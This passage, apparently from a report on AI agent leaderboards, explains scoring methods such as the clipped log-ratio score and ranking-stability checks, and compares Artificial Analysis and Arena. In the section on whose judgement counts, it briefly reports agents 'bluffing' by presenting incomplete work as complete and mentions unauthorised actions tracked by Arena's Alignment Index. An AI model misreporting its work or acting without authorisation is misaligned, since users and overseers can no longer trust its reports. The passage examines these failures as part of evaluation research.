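Pass-or-fail scoring, as on GSO, keeps one task from dominating the overall score but gives no credit for beating the expert. The missing credit matters more as agents improve. Chen and colleagues looked at the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks where the expert's patch met the benchmark's requirements in every run, and found that on 384 of them, at least one of ten public agents matched the expert.

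On ALE-Bench, an agent can exceed a typical human result by even more. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) takes its 40 problems from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one problem, contestants write a program that plans a short delivery route with a given number of pickups and drop-offs. Nobody knows the best possible solutions, so contestants keep improving their programs, sometimes for two weeks. An agent's rank among the human contestants determines its performance on each problem, a number usually between 0 and 3,500, and the benchmark's score is the arithmetic mean of these numbers.

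AtCoder's rating for human contestants gives more credit for exceptional results than an average does, to encourage them to take risks. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1,456, above the human average of 1,414, but its average performance was 1,044, well below the human average of 1,260. Imajuku and colleagues recommend judging AI systems by average performance because one outstanding result can inflate the rating.

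Dong and colleagues rescored 145 models on ALE-Bench, counting a problem as passed if the model did at least as well as the median human contestant. The official average separates the top ten models into three tiers. Under pass/fail scoring, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and all of the top ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail scoring does not count the size of those margins.

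Raising the pass threshold didn't solve the problem, because a single threshold can separate only agents whose results fall near it. When a pass required matching the contest winner, the top ten models released after 2025 split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem.

Some pass-or-fail tests measure a quantity but report only whether it meets a limit. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent has to speed up a database query, and the test times the query only to check that it is fast enough. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and reran 13 of them with the measurements visible. In one of those, which involves speeding up an investment calculation, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9, while the other two had 1.3. With three attempts per task, results like this are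 better evidence about single tasks than about the models' overall order.

### The clipped log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a score that gives credit beyond the reference but limits how much one task can count:

s = G · min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

Here J is the measured quantity, such as the running time. J_base is its value for a baseline, such as the unimproved code, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference, such as the expert's code. G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't. If a program takes 100 seconds and the expert cuts this to 25, an agent that cuts it to 50 scores 0.5, because the agent halved the time once and the expert halved it twice. At 25 seconds the agent scores 1, and at 6.25 seconds it scores 2. The score can't go above 3 or below 0, and the benchmark's result is the arithmetic mean of the task scores.

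The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit, such as seconds or minutes, so it must be a function f of the ratio x = J / J_base. Scores for successive improvements should also add, so that a twofold speedup and then a threefold one together score the same as a sixfold one. This means f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy it have the form k · log x. Dividing by log(J_ref / J_base) sets k so that the reference scores 1.

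The second requirement is a value judgement. Someone who pays for computing time saves 50 seconds when a 100-second program becomes twice as fast, but only 25 more when its speed doubles again. Both doublings raise the score by the same amount. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so Smith's objection that the geometric mean doesn't track total time applies too.

The alternatives that Dong and colleagues tested also had problems. With a linear score, which measures progress from baseline to reference without a logarithm, the highest-scoring 5% of ALE-Bench tasks supplied 79% of the total, compared with 11% with logarithms. SWE-fficiency has the opposite problem, because its worst tasks dominate the score. When each run was ranked against a pool of others, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs.

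The upper limit keeps a task with a weak reference from dominating the score. On SWE-fficiency, the expert speedup on one task is only 1.001, and without a limit that task would make up a third of the score. On ALE-Bench, the exact limit seems to matter little, since setting it at 2 or removing it barely changed the agreement with the contest rating.

The lower limit may be harder to accept, because a patch that makes a program ten times slower scores 0, the same as a patch that changes nothing. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to penalize slowdowns, so the log-ratio score would be a poor replacement for anyone who shares that aim.

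Dividing by the reference still gives some tasks more influence than others. On the pandas task where the expert's speedup was 20.5, the agent's speedup of 2.3 scores 0.28. On the task where the expert's speedup was 1.38, GPT-5 mini's speedup of 1.98 scores 2.1. The smaller speedup scores over seven times as high because the expert left more room for improvement. That is sensible for comparing agents with experts, but not for estimating how much computing time an agent would save.

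On ALE-Bench, the new score restores the three tiers that pass-or-fail scoring had merged. It separates the best models better than the pass rate does, but its overall order agrees with the contest rating only about as well. That agreement is limited support, since Imajuku and colleagues advise against using the contest rating for AI. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the new score produced three tiers, while the official pass-or-fail score produced four.

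### A composite that ranked models by cost

Dong and colleagues report cost separately from the score. As a test, they combined quality and cost on ALE-Bench and compared the resulting order with the contest rating using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models released after 2025, τ was −0.35, so the composite reversed about two thirds of the pairs. Raising λ, the exchange rate between quality and cost, from 0.5 to 2 made 129 of 137 adjacent pairs change places.

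They conclude that such a composite ranks cost instead of quality. For this composite the conclusion seems right. They describe λ as the proportional gain in quality that makes up for a proportional increase in cost, which suggests a score like this:

log(quality) − λ · log(cost)

In proportional terms, costs vary far more than quality. In the 2025 results of Imajuku and colleagues, o3 cost $0.734 per problem and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.006, a 122-fold difference. Their average performances were 1,044 and 563, less than a twofold difference. With λ at 1, o3 would need 122 times the quality to tie with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and even with λ at 0.5 it would need 11 times. Dong and colleagues studied other models and may have measured quality differently, but a similar imbalance would explain their result. The invented board of A and B had the same problem, with cost affecting the ranking much more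 than its small stated weight suggested.

Trading points against dollars at a fixed rate gives a very different answer. o3 cost 73 cents more per problem and scored 481 points higher, so it ranks first unless saving a dollar is worth more than about 660 points. A delivery company that will use the program every day would hardly give up 481 points to save 73 cents. Taking the logarithm of cost treats a rise from one cent to two the same as a rise from $100 to $200. That could make sense for someone with a fixed budget who can run a cheaper agent more often, but few other buyers think about cost this way.

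A negative correlation with the contest rating isn't necessarily a fault, either. The rating ignores cost, so any score that weights cost heavily should rank models differently when better models cost more. Such a score is misleading only if it is presented as a measure of quality.

The 129 reversals are also little evidence about models further apart in the ranking. Two models tie when λ equals the gap between their log qualities divided by the gap between their log costs. If the 137 pairs are neighbours under the composite at a λ of about 1, they are nearly tied there. Most pairs in which one model is better and the other cheaper will then tie exactly at some λ close to 1, so raising λ from 0.5 to 2 will reverse them.

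The result therefore counts against this composite more than against composites in general. But sensitivity to λ also affects scores in dollars, as the change of leader on the Open Agent Leaderboard showed. Dong and colleagues suggest that anyone who claims a lead should state the range of λ over which it holds. A buyer who knows what a failure costs could then check whether their own λ falls within that range.

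## Artificial Analysis and Arena: a benchmark index beside a ranking from real use

The leaderboards covered so far use tasks that their developers chose in advance. Artificial Analysis also uses fixed tasks, and combines many benchmarks into one index. Arena, a company whose website gives people access to many AI models, ranks agents on whatever its users ask them to do. In June 2026 the two rankings agreed on most of the models that appeared in both, but each company has changed its method often enough that some models' ranks changed when the models themselves hadn't.

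### What goes into the Intelligence Index

Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, has four categories that each count for 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office apps) | 5% | 657 | 1 |
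| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

Models use tools on six of the index's nine benchmarks, and those six carry 70% of the weight. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same agent software on a given benchmark, so the index mainly compares models rather than complete products.

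The stated weights again differ from each benchmark's actual influence. One CritPt problem is worth 0.25 index points, and one HLE-Diamond question is worth 0.01. Artificial Analysis also left out 30 of CritPt's 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Those problems couldn't distinguish the seven models, but removing them raised each remaining problem's share of the CritPt score from 1/70 to 1/40. Differences between those models on CritPt therefore affect the index 75% more than they would with all 70 problems, although the stated weight is 10% either way.

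AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result isn't a percentage. Language models check each submission against a list of criteria and also compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, a scale first used for chess players, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

(Elo − 500) / 2000

A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 0.75 points on the index. Because the bounds are fixed, a bad newcomer can't stretch the scale, as agent Z did in the first section. Artificial Analysis also freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so later arrivals can't change its total.

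The published Elo rating can still change after that, so Raschka (2026), a researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns against recalculating the official total from the published values. The difference can be tiny, as with Mistral Large 4, where Raschka's four category scores average 26.05 and the official total is 26.0.

AA-Omniscience contributes two components to the index, 10% for correct answers and 5% for avoiding false ones. A model that declined every question would get the full 5% but none of the 10%. This scoring may suit someone who worries about confident mistakes.

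### Cost, tokens and time beside the score

The Coding Agent Index, described in the first section, leaves cost, token use and time out of its score. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* explains that a higher score doesn't make an agent the best for every workflow, because users differ in the work they do and in the cost and delay they can accept.

Keeping cost separate also prevents a price cut from changing the quality ranking. Artificial Analysis calculates cost from the token counts and current measurements of how often a provider reuses recently processed text at a discount, so the listed cost can change without a new test. The calculation uses pay-per-token prices, although many people pay for coding agents by subscription. Time covers the whole task, including the agent's commands and file edits.

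Some rows reflect more than one model, because some agents switch to another model, often a weaker one, when the first refuses a task on safety grounds. Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt as usual. Attempts that end in a refusal score zero, so refusals can lower the index score by no more than the share of attempts they block, which Artificial Analysis publishes. If refusals block 2% of attempts, they can have lowered the score by at most 2 points.

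### New versions and unchanged models

Only 35% of the weight in version 5.0 is on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis kept unchanged from version 4.3. Another 35% is on revisions or replacements of earlier benchmarks, and 30% is on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are new to the index. None of the ten benchmarks in version 4.0, released in January 2026, remains in its original form.

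Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 at the start of June, under version 4.0. In July, it scored 56 under version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The score fell because the new version had harder tasks and different weights, not because the model had become worse.

Revisions to the index have also changed the order of models. Under version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to the news site Aigazine. Under version 4.0, Claude scored 49 and Gemini scored 48, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second under version 4.2. Later that month, version 4.3 replaced benchmarks carrying 15% of the index's weight, and Artificial Analysis listed both models at 53.

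These changes differ from the rank reversal on the invented board, where A and B swapped places even though their results stayed the same. New benchmarks produce new results, so a change of order may reflect real differences in what the models can do. But a model losing first place after a revision doesn't show that a competitor has improved. The 3-point lead that became a 1-point deficit was also small.

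Artificial Analysis has good reasons to revise the index. It removed the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it. It has also raised the weight of private tests, which developers can't easily train on, from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.0. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

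The Coding Agent Index has changed even faster, with eight versions between May and November 2026. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that AI developers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful tests for the best models. The frequent revisions fit that view.

### How Arena measures net improvement

In Arena's Agent Mode, models can search the web, write files and run commands in a temporary workspace. When a user starts a session, Arena picks a model at random and doesn't reveal which one. It then ranks the models by what happens in the sessions. Its older chat leaderboards are based on users' votes between two anonymous answers.

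Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of users and tasks. If users chose the model themselves, they might give their hardest problems to the one they trusted most, and that model could have a low success rate despite being the best.

Arena's main measure since the launch in June 2026 has been "net improvement", the difference between a model's results and those of an average model. For one kind of result, Arena defines it in effect as

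net improvement = the model's average result − the mean of all models' average results

Every model counts equally in the second term. The calculation gives recent sessions more weight and corrects for differences in how often the system picks each model. Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate.

In an invented example, three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions. Subtracting the 50% average gives net improvements of +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model with a 70% success rate joins, the average rises to 55%, and the first three drop to +5, −5 and −15. Arena (2026) warns that a model's number can change when a competitor joins, but subtracting the average can't by itself reorder the existing models, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

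As of November 2026, the headline score is the equal-weighted average of four signals:

- Task Completion is based on whether users finally approve or disapprove of the result.
- Praise vs Complaint compares the positive and negative things that users write during a task.
- Steerability is about whether the agent does what users want, including after they correct it.
- Bash Reliability is about how often the agent's own mistakes make its commands fail.

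Two of these signals used to reward agents for making mistakes they could then fix. Steerability counted only what happened after a correction, so an agent that got things right the first time earned no credit. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena changed the definition on September 30 to cover every turn it can judge. The command-line signal had the same flaw, because it measured only how quickly an agent recovered from an error. When Arena replaced it with failures per command on October 12, it announced that many models had shifted. As with Artificial Analysis's revisions, the models shifted because the measurement changed.

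The old definitions also show a limit of random assignment. Random assignment makes the sessions comparable when they start, but a model's behaviour affects which sessions produce a signal. Task Completion may still have this problem, since it depends on users clicking a button. If satisfied users of one model tend to leave without clicking, and satisfied users of another tend to click "approve", the second model will look better than it is.

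### What counts as a task, and what it costs

A session can contain several tasks, so Arena splits it where the user moves on to another task. In its example, a user asks for a piece of sheet music arranged for the violin and discusses the details over four turns. The task ends when the agent delivers the final arrangement.

Arena calculates cost from at most the first three tasks in a session. Tasks cost more as the conversation gets longer, and users stay longer with models they like. Without the limit, a model could look expensive because people kept using it.

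The main cost figure is the median. Arena explains the three-task limit but not the choice of median. It probably chose the median because a few very expensive tasks can dominate an average. If nine tasks cost $1 each and a tenth costs $91, the median is $1 and the average is $10. The median describes a typical task better, but a company paying for all ten needs the average. Arena also lets readers see the cost that 95% of tasks stay below, which helps with budgeting for expensive ones.

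On November 22, 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 entries and about 1.06 million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort came first with 1,487 points, at a median of $33.11 and one hour per task. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort came second with 1,380 points, at $8.60 and 26 minutes. On the Task Completion signal, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, and Fable 5.2 was second, only four points ahead of Opus 5.5. Fable's 107-point overall lead over Opus therefore seems to come mostly from the other signals. Someone who cares only about finished tasks would have much less reason to pay nearly four times as much for Fable.

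### The same models on both boards

Arena launched its agent ranking on June 4, 2026. The table compares eight models that had published scores on both boards around that date, and ranks them only against each other. The net improvements come from Arena's launch announcement. The index scores are from version 4.0. The score for Kimi K2.6 comes from a May 31 list on lmlearning.cn, and the other seven come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), dated June 7.

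| Model | Intelligence Index | Place | Net improvement on Arena | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 1 | +10.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 2 | +9.5% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 3 | +1.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 4 | +8.9% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3 | 5 | +0.4% | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 6 | −0.6% | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.2 | 7 | −25.1% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 8 | −1.9% | 7 |

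The two leaderboards rank 2 of the 28 pairs of models in opposite orders: Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two unrelated rankings of eight models would differ on 14 pairs on average, and the chance that they would differ on two or fewer is less than 1 in 1,000.

The sizes of the gaps between models match much less closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are practically tied on the index but 7.5 points apart on Arena. Grok 4.3 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the index but 23 points behind it on Arena.

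Model settings could explain some of this. Arena's launch board lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 twice each, and the table uses the better entry for each. With the lower entries, GPT-5.4 would move into first place on Arena, and the number of disagreements would rise from two to four. Four days after the launch, Arena added a separate entry for Grok 4.3 at high reasoning effort, so the model's earlier poor result came from a different setting.

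Besides effort, the two differed in the tools they gave models. Artificial Analysis used a different set for each benchmark, while Arena gave all its agents the same general set. Version 4.0 of the index gave its agent category only a quarter of the weight, and much of the rest went to questions that a model answers without tools. Arena's launch score included a fifth signal, since dropped, for whether agents tried to use tools that didn't exist. Even a model that knows a lot of physics can make that mistake often. Arena may also switch a session to another model when a response is likely to fail, so a few sessions reflect two models.

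In August, the boards agreed on the order of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. By November they differed near the top. Artificial Analysis announced GPT-6.2 Astra as the second-best model on its Intelligence Index, but on Arena's Coding Index it came sixth, behind five entries from four other models. It was 67 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but only 2 behind the same model at high effort, so the effort setting mattered about as much as the choice of model. This comparison is looser than the one in June because Arena's index covers only coding sessions, while coding makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index.

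The June agreement is some evidence that both boards can separate strong models from weaker ones. It is little help in choosing between closely matched models, and it doesn't prove that either board predicts results at work. For example, both could reward the same polished but wrong answers.

*Computer Agent Arena* (2026), a platform where people compare two agents that operate a computer, also reports that fixed benchmarks differ substantially from evaluations driven by users.

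### Whose tasks, and whose judgement

Arena's overall ranking depends on which tasks its users choose. In one week, they gave Agent Mode about 160,000 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% and debugging 8.9%, while research, planning, and image or video work made up a little over 10% each. A company whose staff mostly debug old software has very different needs.

Arena's category rankings show how much the mix of tasks affects a model's overall rank. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 at high effort led the overall and office work rankings, but GPT-5.6 Sol led for code. Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall and third for chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for code. An overall ranking, even one based on millions of sessions, can therefore be a poor guide for any group whose needs differ from the average. Artificial Analysis has a similar problem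 because it gives its four categories equal weight, a mix that represents no particular user.

Users also can't always tell whether an agent has done the job. They can see that a web page looks right, but may miss a security flaw in the code or an invented figure in a report. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If a user believes the agent and clicks "approve", the bluff raises the agent's Task Completion score.

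In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index that measures such false claims, along with unauthorised actions and statements wrongly attributed to the user. It complements the main ranking, whose four signals don't include these failures. Fixed tests can also catch some errors that users miss, if the tests are sound.

Neither board tracks what happens to the work after the test or session ends. FrontierCode comes closer than most benchmarks because it grades whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, about half of the passing patches didn't meet that standard. But a merged change can still cause trouble later, and an approved report can lead to a bad decision. To measure these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign different agents to workers and compare the quality and cost of their finished work weeks or months later.

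### Private tests and the best of many tries

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena's chat leaderboards and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to tune their models to Arena users' tastes.

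Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. PinchBench had a similar problem when it ranked models by their best run.

Arena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't use them. Equal access would make the practice fairer, but scores would still be inflated, and developers with more money could still prepare more versions. Counting only the votes cast after a model's release would remove the inflation, because it would exclude the lucky votes that helped select the model.

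In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons of two models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both biases and removes their effects from the scores. The agent ranking doesn't use these votes, so it avoids both biases. However, a developer who could test several agents privately and release the one with the best score would still benefit from luck.

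## How to check whether a leaderboard's order is consistent

The faults in the previous sections took different forms, but eight checks would catch most of them:

1. Recalculate each final score from its columns.
2. Test whether the columns are possible together.
3. Look for an agent that ranks above one that dominates it.
4. Find out whether any non-negative weights could produce the order.
5. Find the weights or exchange rates over which a lead holds.
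6. Remove one agent at a time and see whether others swap places.
7. Check how many tasks each agent attempted, how many runs the grader scored, and which version of the grader scored them.
8. Resample the tasks and see how often the order changes.

Checks 1 to 6 need only the published columns and the formula, while 7 and 8 need records of the runs. It makes sense to check the arithmetic first, because resampling tasks is of little use if the score was calculated incorrectly.

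### An invented board with three faults

This hypothetical leaderboard uses the formula from the first section, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It converts cost and time into scores from 0 to 1 using fixed bounds. Each agent should have attempted every task four times.

| Agent | Task success | Attempt success | Cost score | Time score | Published score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
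| L | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| K | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| M | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.685 |

M's weighted columns add up to 0.32 + 0.195 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.685, so M should be ranked first instead of last. Its published score is 0.05 lower, which is exactly M's time term, so someone may have left that term out. Rounding can't explain the gap. If the columns are correct to two decimals, each is off by at most 0.005, and so is their weighted sum, because the weights add up to 1.

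L's score is calculated correctly from its columns, but the columns are inconsistent with each other. With k attempts at every task, each solved task contributes between 1 and k successes, and each unsolved task contributes none. If S is task success, attempt success must be between S/k and S. L's attempt success must therefore be between 0.175 and 0.70, so the listed 0.75 is impossible.

The upper bound is lower if an agent stops at its first success. At best, it solves each solvable task on the first attempt but still spends k attempts on each of the others, so its attempt success is at most

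S / (S + k(1 − S))

For K and M, this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.50. Both have higher values, so they can't have stopped at the first success unless their columns are wrong too.

Impossible values can come from unequal numbers of attempts per task, as well as from typing errors. For example, an agent that succeeds in all four attempts at one task and fails its only attempt at another has a task success of 0.50 and an attempt success of 0.80. L may also have had unequal numbers of attempts.

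If L's attempt success is wrong, L can score at most 0.650, and M ranks first. If L's task success is wrong, the true value is at least 0.75, so L scores at least 0.685 and ties with M or beats it. Determining which agent is first requires checking the run records.

The board also ranks K above M, although M dominates K. M matches K on task success and time, and is better on attempt success and cost. Correcting M's score fixes the order, but a reader could have spotted the error without knowing the weights, because no non-negative weights can put K ahead of M. On a real leaderboard, such an order could also mean that the formula includes a measure that isn't shown in the columns.

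### Whether any weights fit

Sometimes no weighted average of the columns can produce a leaderboard's order, even if no agent dominates another. Suppose agents D, E and J have results of (0.9, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9) in two columns, and a leaderboard ranks them E, D, J. E beats D only if the first column has less than a third of the weight, and D beats J only if that column has more than half, so no weights can produce this order.

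With more agents and columns, linear programming can answer the same question. It finds the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, and common spreadsheet programs can do it. Number the agents in their published order, and let x_ij be the result of agent i in column j. The program looks for the weights w_j that make the smallest gap between neighbours, t, as large as possible:

maximise t, subject to

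Σ_j w_j · (x_ij − x_(i+1)j) ≥ t for each pair of neighbours

w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

If the largest t is positive, some weights produce the order. If it is zero, weights can produce the order only with ties, and if it is negative, no weights can. For E, D and J, the largest t is −0.067, so no weights produce their order.

If no set of weights reproduces the order, it didn't come from a weighted sum of these columns. The leaderboard's maintainers may have used a different kind of rule, but they should then say so. Finding weights that fit is weaker evidence that the order did come from a weighted sum, especially on a board with few agents and many columns, where some set of weights will fit almost any order.

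### How much of the weight range supports a lead

The switching-weight formula above gives the weight at which two agents tie when each leads on one component. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) shows why the same approach works for a whole ranking. Each pair's order is a linear inequality in the weights, so the weights that produce a given ranking form a region without gaps. If two sets of weights produce the same ranking, any weighted average of them does too.

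In their example, a hiring committee scores three candidates on aptitude and experience. The first has 97 and 95, the second 99 and 89, and the third 84 and 94. The candidates rank in this order as long as aptitude's weight is between 0.25 and 0.75. Above that range the second candidate overtakes the first, and below it the third overtakes the second.

*On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) measures a ranking's stability as the share of all possible weights that produce it. The paper warns that a small share may mean someone picked the weights to get a particular result. For example, the CSMetrics ranking of computer science departments combines two citation measures, and changing their weights produces 336 different orders of the top 100 departments. One setting put Cornell 11th, in an order that only 0.3% of the possible weights produce. The most stable order,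 which 2% of the weights produce, put Cornell 10th.

But 0.3% is also the average share when there are 336 orders. In a long list, almost any change of weights will swap two neighbours somewhere, so a low figure is poor evidence of cherry-picking. Chen and Jagadish therefore give partial credit to similar orders:

general stability = Σ (share of weights that produce an order) · e^(−its distance from the published order)

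The user chooses how to measure the distance between rankings. In another example, two rankings each come from 20% of the weights, but the first scores 0.42 and the second 0.21, because most of the remaining weights produce orders close to the first and far from the second.

Someone who cares only about the winner can set the distance between two orders to zero if they have the same winner and to infinity if they don't. The formula then gives the share of weights under which the leader stays first. With the official t-match scale, the AssetOpsBench winner led at execution weights from 0.564 to almost 1, or 44% of the full range. If only weights between 0.5 and 0.7 are reasonable, the share is 68%. The share depends heavily on the range of weights considered, so it is best to choose that range before calculating.

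### Removing an agent

On the invented board of A, B and Z, adding Z reversed the order of A and B. You can check a real board for the same fault by removing each agent in turn, rescaling the columns without it, and recalculating the scores. This tests only agents already on the board, so it also helps to add an invented agent that does badly on everything. Fixed bounds on cost and time, like those on the board of K, L and M, prevent this kind of swap.

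Averaging ranks can also make two models swap places when another model is added. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied HELM MMLU, which records several measures for language models on 57 subjects. For world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, and Claude dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on time without affecting GPT-3.5. They found similar swaps in 44 of the 57 subjects.

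### Coverage, grading and versions

Missing tasks distorted PinchBench's first leaderboard, and ungraded conversations distorted part of HAL. To rule out such faults, a reader needs to know, for each row, the share of tasks the agent attempted, the share of its runs that the grader scored, and the grader's version. Liu also recommends stating the version of the task data and publishing a list of changed results after any re-grading.

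Rerunning a leaderboard's published code isn't enough, because it will reproduce any errors in that code. Liu found the errors in HAL and τ²-bench only by recalculating the scores from lower-level records. To check costs, Liu suggests dividing the total logged tokens by the tokens in the outermost calls. A ratio of exactly two would be a clear sign of double counting.

Readers often can't find even basic facts about a run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), a May 2026 audit, describes two reports that used different scaffolds and gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. Before the audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still didn't know which report to cite.

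They then scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields: the benchmark's version and tasks, the scaffold and its environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a count of failures by cause. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the agents or identified the exact software environment. The exact environment matters because a name such as "latest" can refer to different software a year later.

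One auditor did all the scoring, and some of it is doubtful. The scaffold field, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, raises the agent papers' average, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that it lowers it. In their table, the agent papers average 0.44 on that field, and their overall average would drop to 0.36 without it. The audit also gave a paper on the programming benchmark MBPP full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, but gave the SWE-bench paper none for similar information. The agent papers would still score lower than the older ones if both papers got zero on cost. The audit measures only what the papers disclose, so a careful experiment with a poor write-up can score low.

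### Resampling the tasks

The last check estimates how much of a leaderboard's order could be due to the choice of tasks. You draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with repeats allowed, and recalculate every agent's score on that sample. You repeat this a few thousand times, using the same sample for all the agents each time so that a sample with many hard tasks doesn't put only some of them at a disadvantage.

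Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. A solves 10 that B fails, and B solves 6 that A fails, so A leads by four percentage points. If we repeatedly draw samples of 100 from these tasks, allowing repeats, A leads in only about 80% of the samples, which is too few to rule out luck. On UnityBench-Mini3D, the official leader came first in only 32% of the samples.

If the tasks come in groups, such as bugs from the same software project, resampling whole groups is safer, because an agent that does well on one task in a group will often do well on the others. Resampling tasks can't show how much results vary between runs. Measuring that variation requires several attempts per task, which the reader can also resample.

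### Huang's procedure for comparing two agents

In September 2026, Huang combined the checks on coverage, grading and chance into a procedure for a single pair of agents. The user first decides which mix of tasks matters, which grader to trust and how large a gap is worth acting on. Huang's default is 2 percentage points. The pair then gets the first of these labels that applies:

| Label | When it applies |
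|---|---|
| Unsupported | An agent has no runs on some kind of task in the chosen mix |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert or official grades and a weaker automatic grader pick different winners |
| Underpowered | The uncertainty interval around the gap includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The chosen mix clearly reverses the published order, or clearly changes the gap by more than 2 points |
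| Stable | None of the above |

The labels come in this order because a precise estimate is of little use if the data don't cover the right tasks. In the AgentRewardBench data, Llama 3.3 had no runs on the VisualWebArena benchmark, so any comparison with Llama 3.3 that includes VisualWebArena is unsupported, however large the gap on the other benchmarks. When Huang left out VisualWebArena, four of the six pairs of agents were stable and two were underpowered.

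Huang tested the procedure on simulated data where the right label was known. In each of five scenarios, the procedure chose that label in 96% to 100% of 300 trials. The name "underpowered" is a little misleading because it also covers a one-point gap measured very precisely, where more tasks would only confirm that the gap is small.

A leaderboard can also have more "stable" pairs because it publishes less data, which leaves fewer ways to test its order. On SWE-bench Verified, only 5 of the 45 top pairs earned this label, while on the Open Agent Leaderboard all 66 pairs among the top 12 did. But the Open Agent Leaderboard releases only averages, so Huang could test whether the order depended on the mix of benchmarks, but not how much it depended on individual tasks.

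Huang also calculates how much the mix of tasks would have to change to erase a lead, and calls the result the sign-flip radius. If π₀ is the original mix, π is a new one and d_x is the lead on tasks of kind x, the radius is

the smallest Σ_x |π_x − π₀_x| for which Σ_x π_x · d_x ≤ 0

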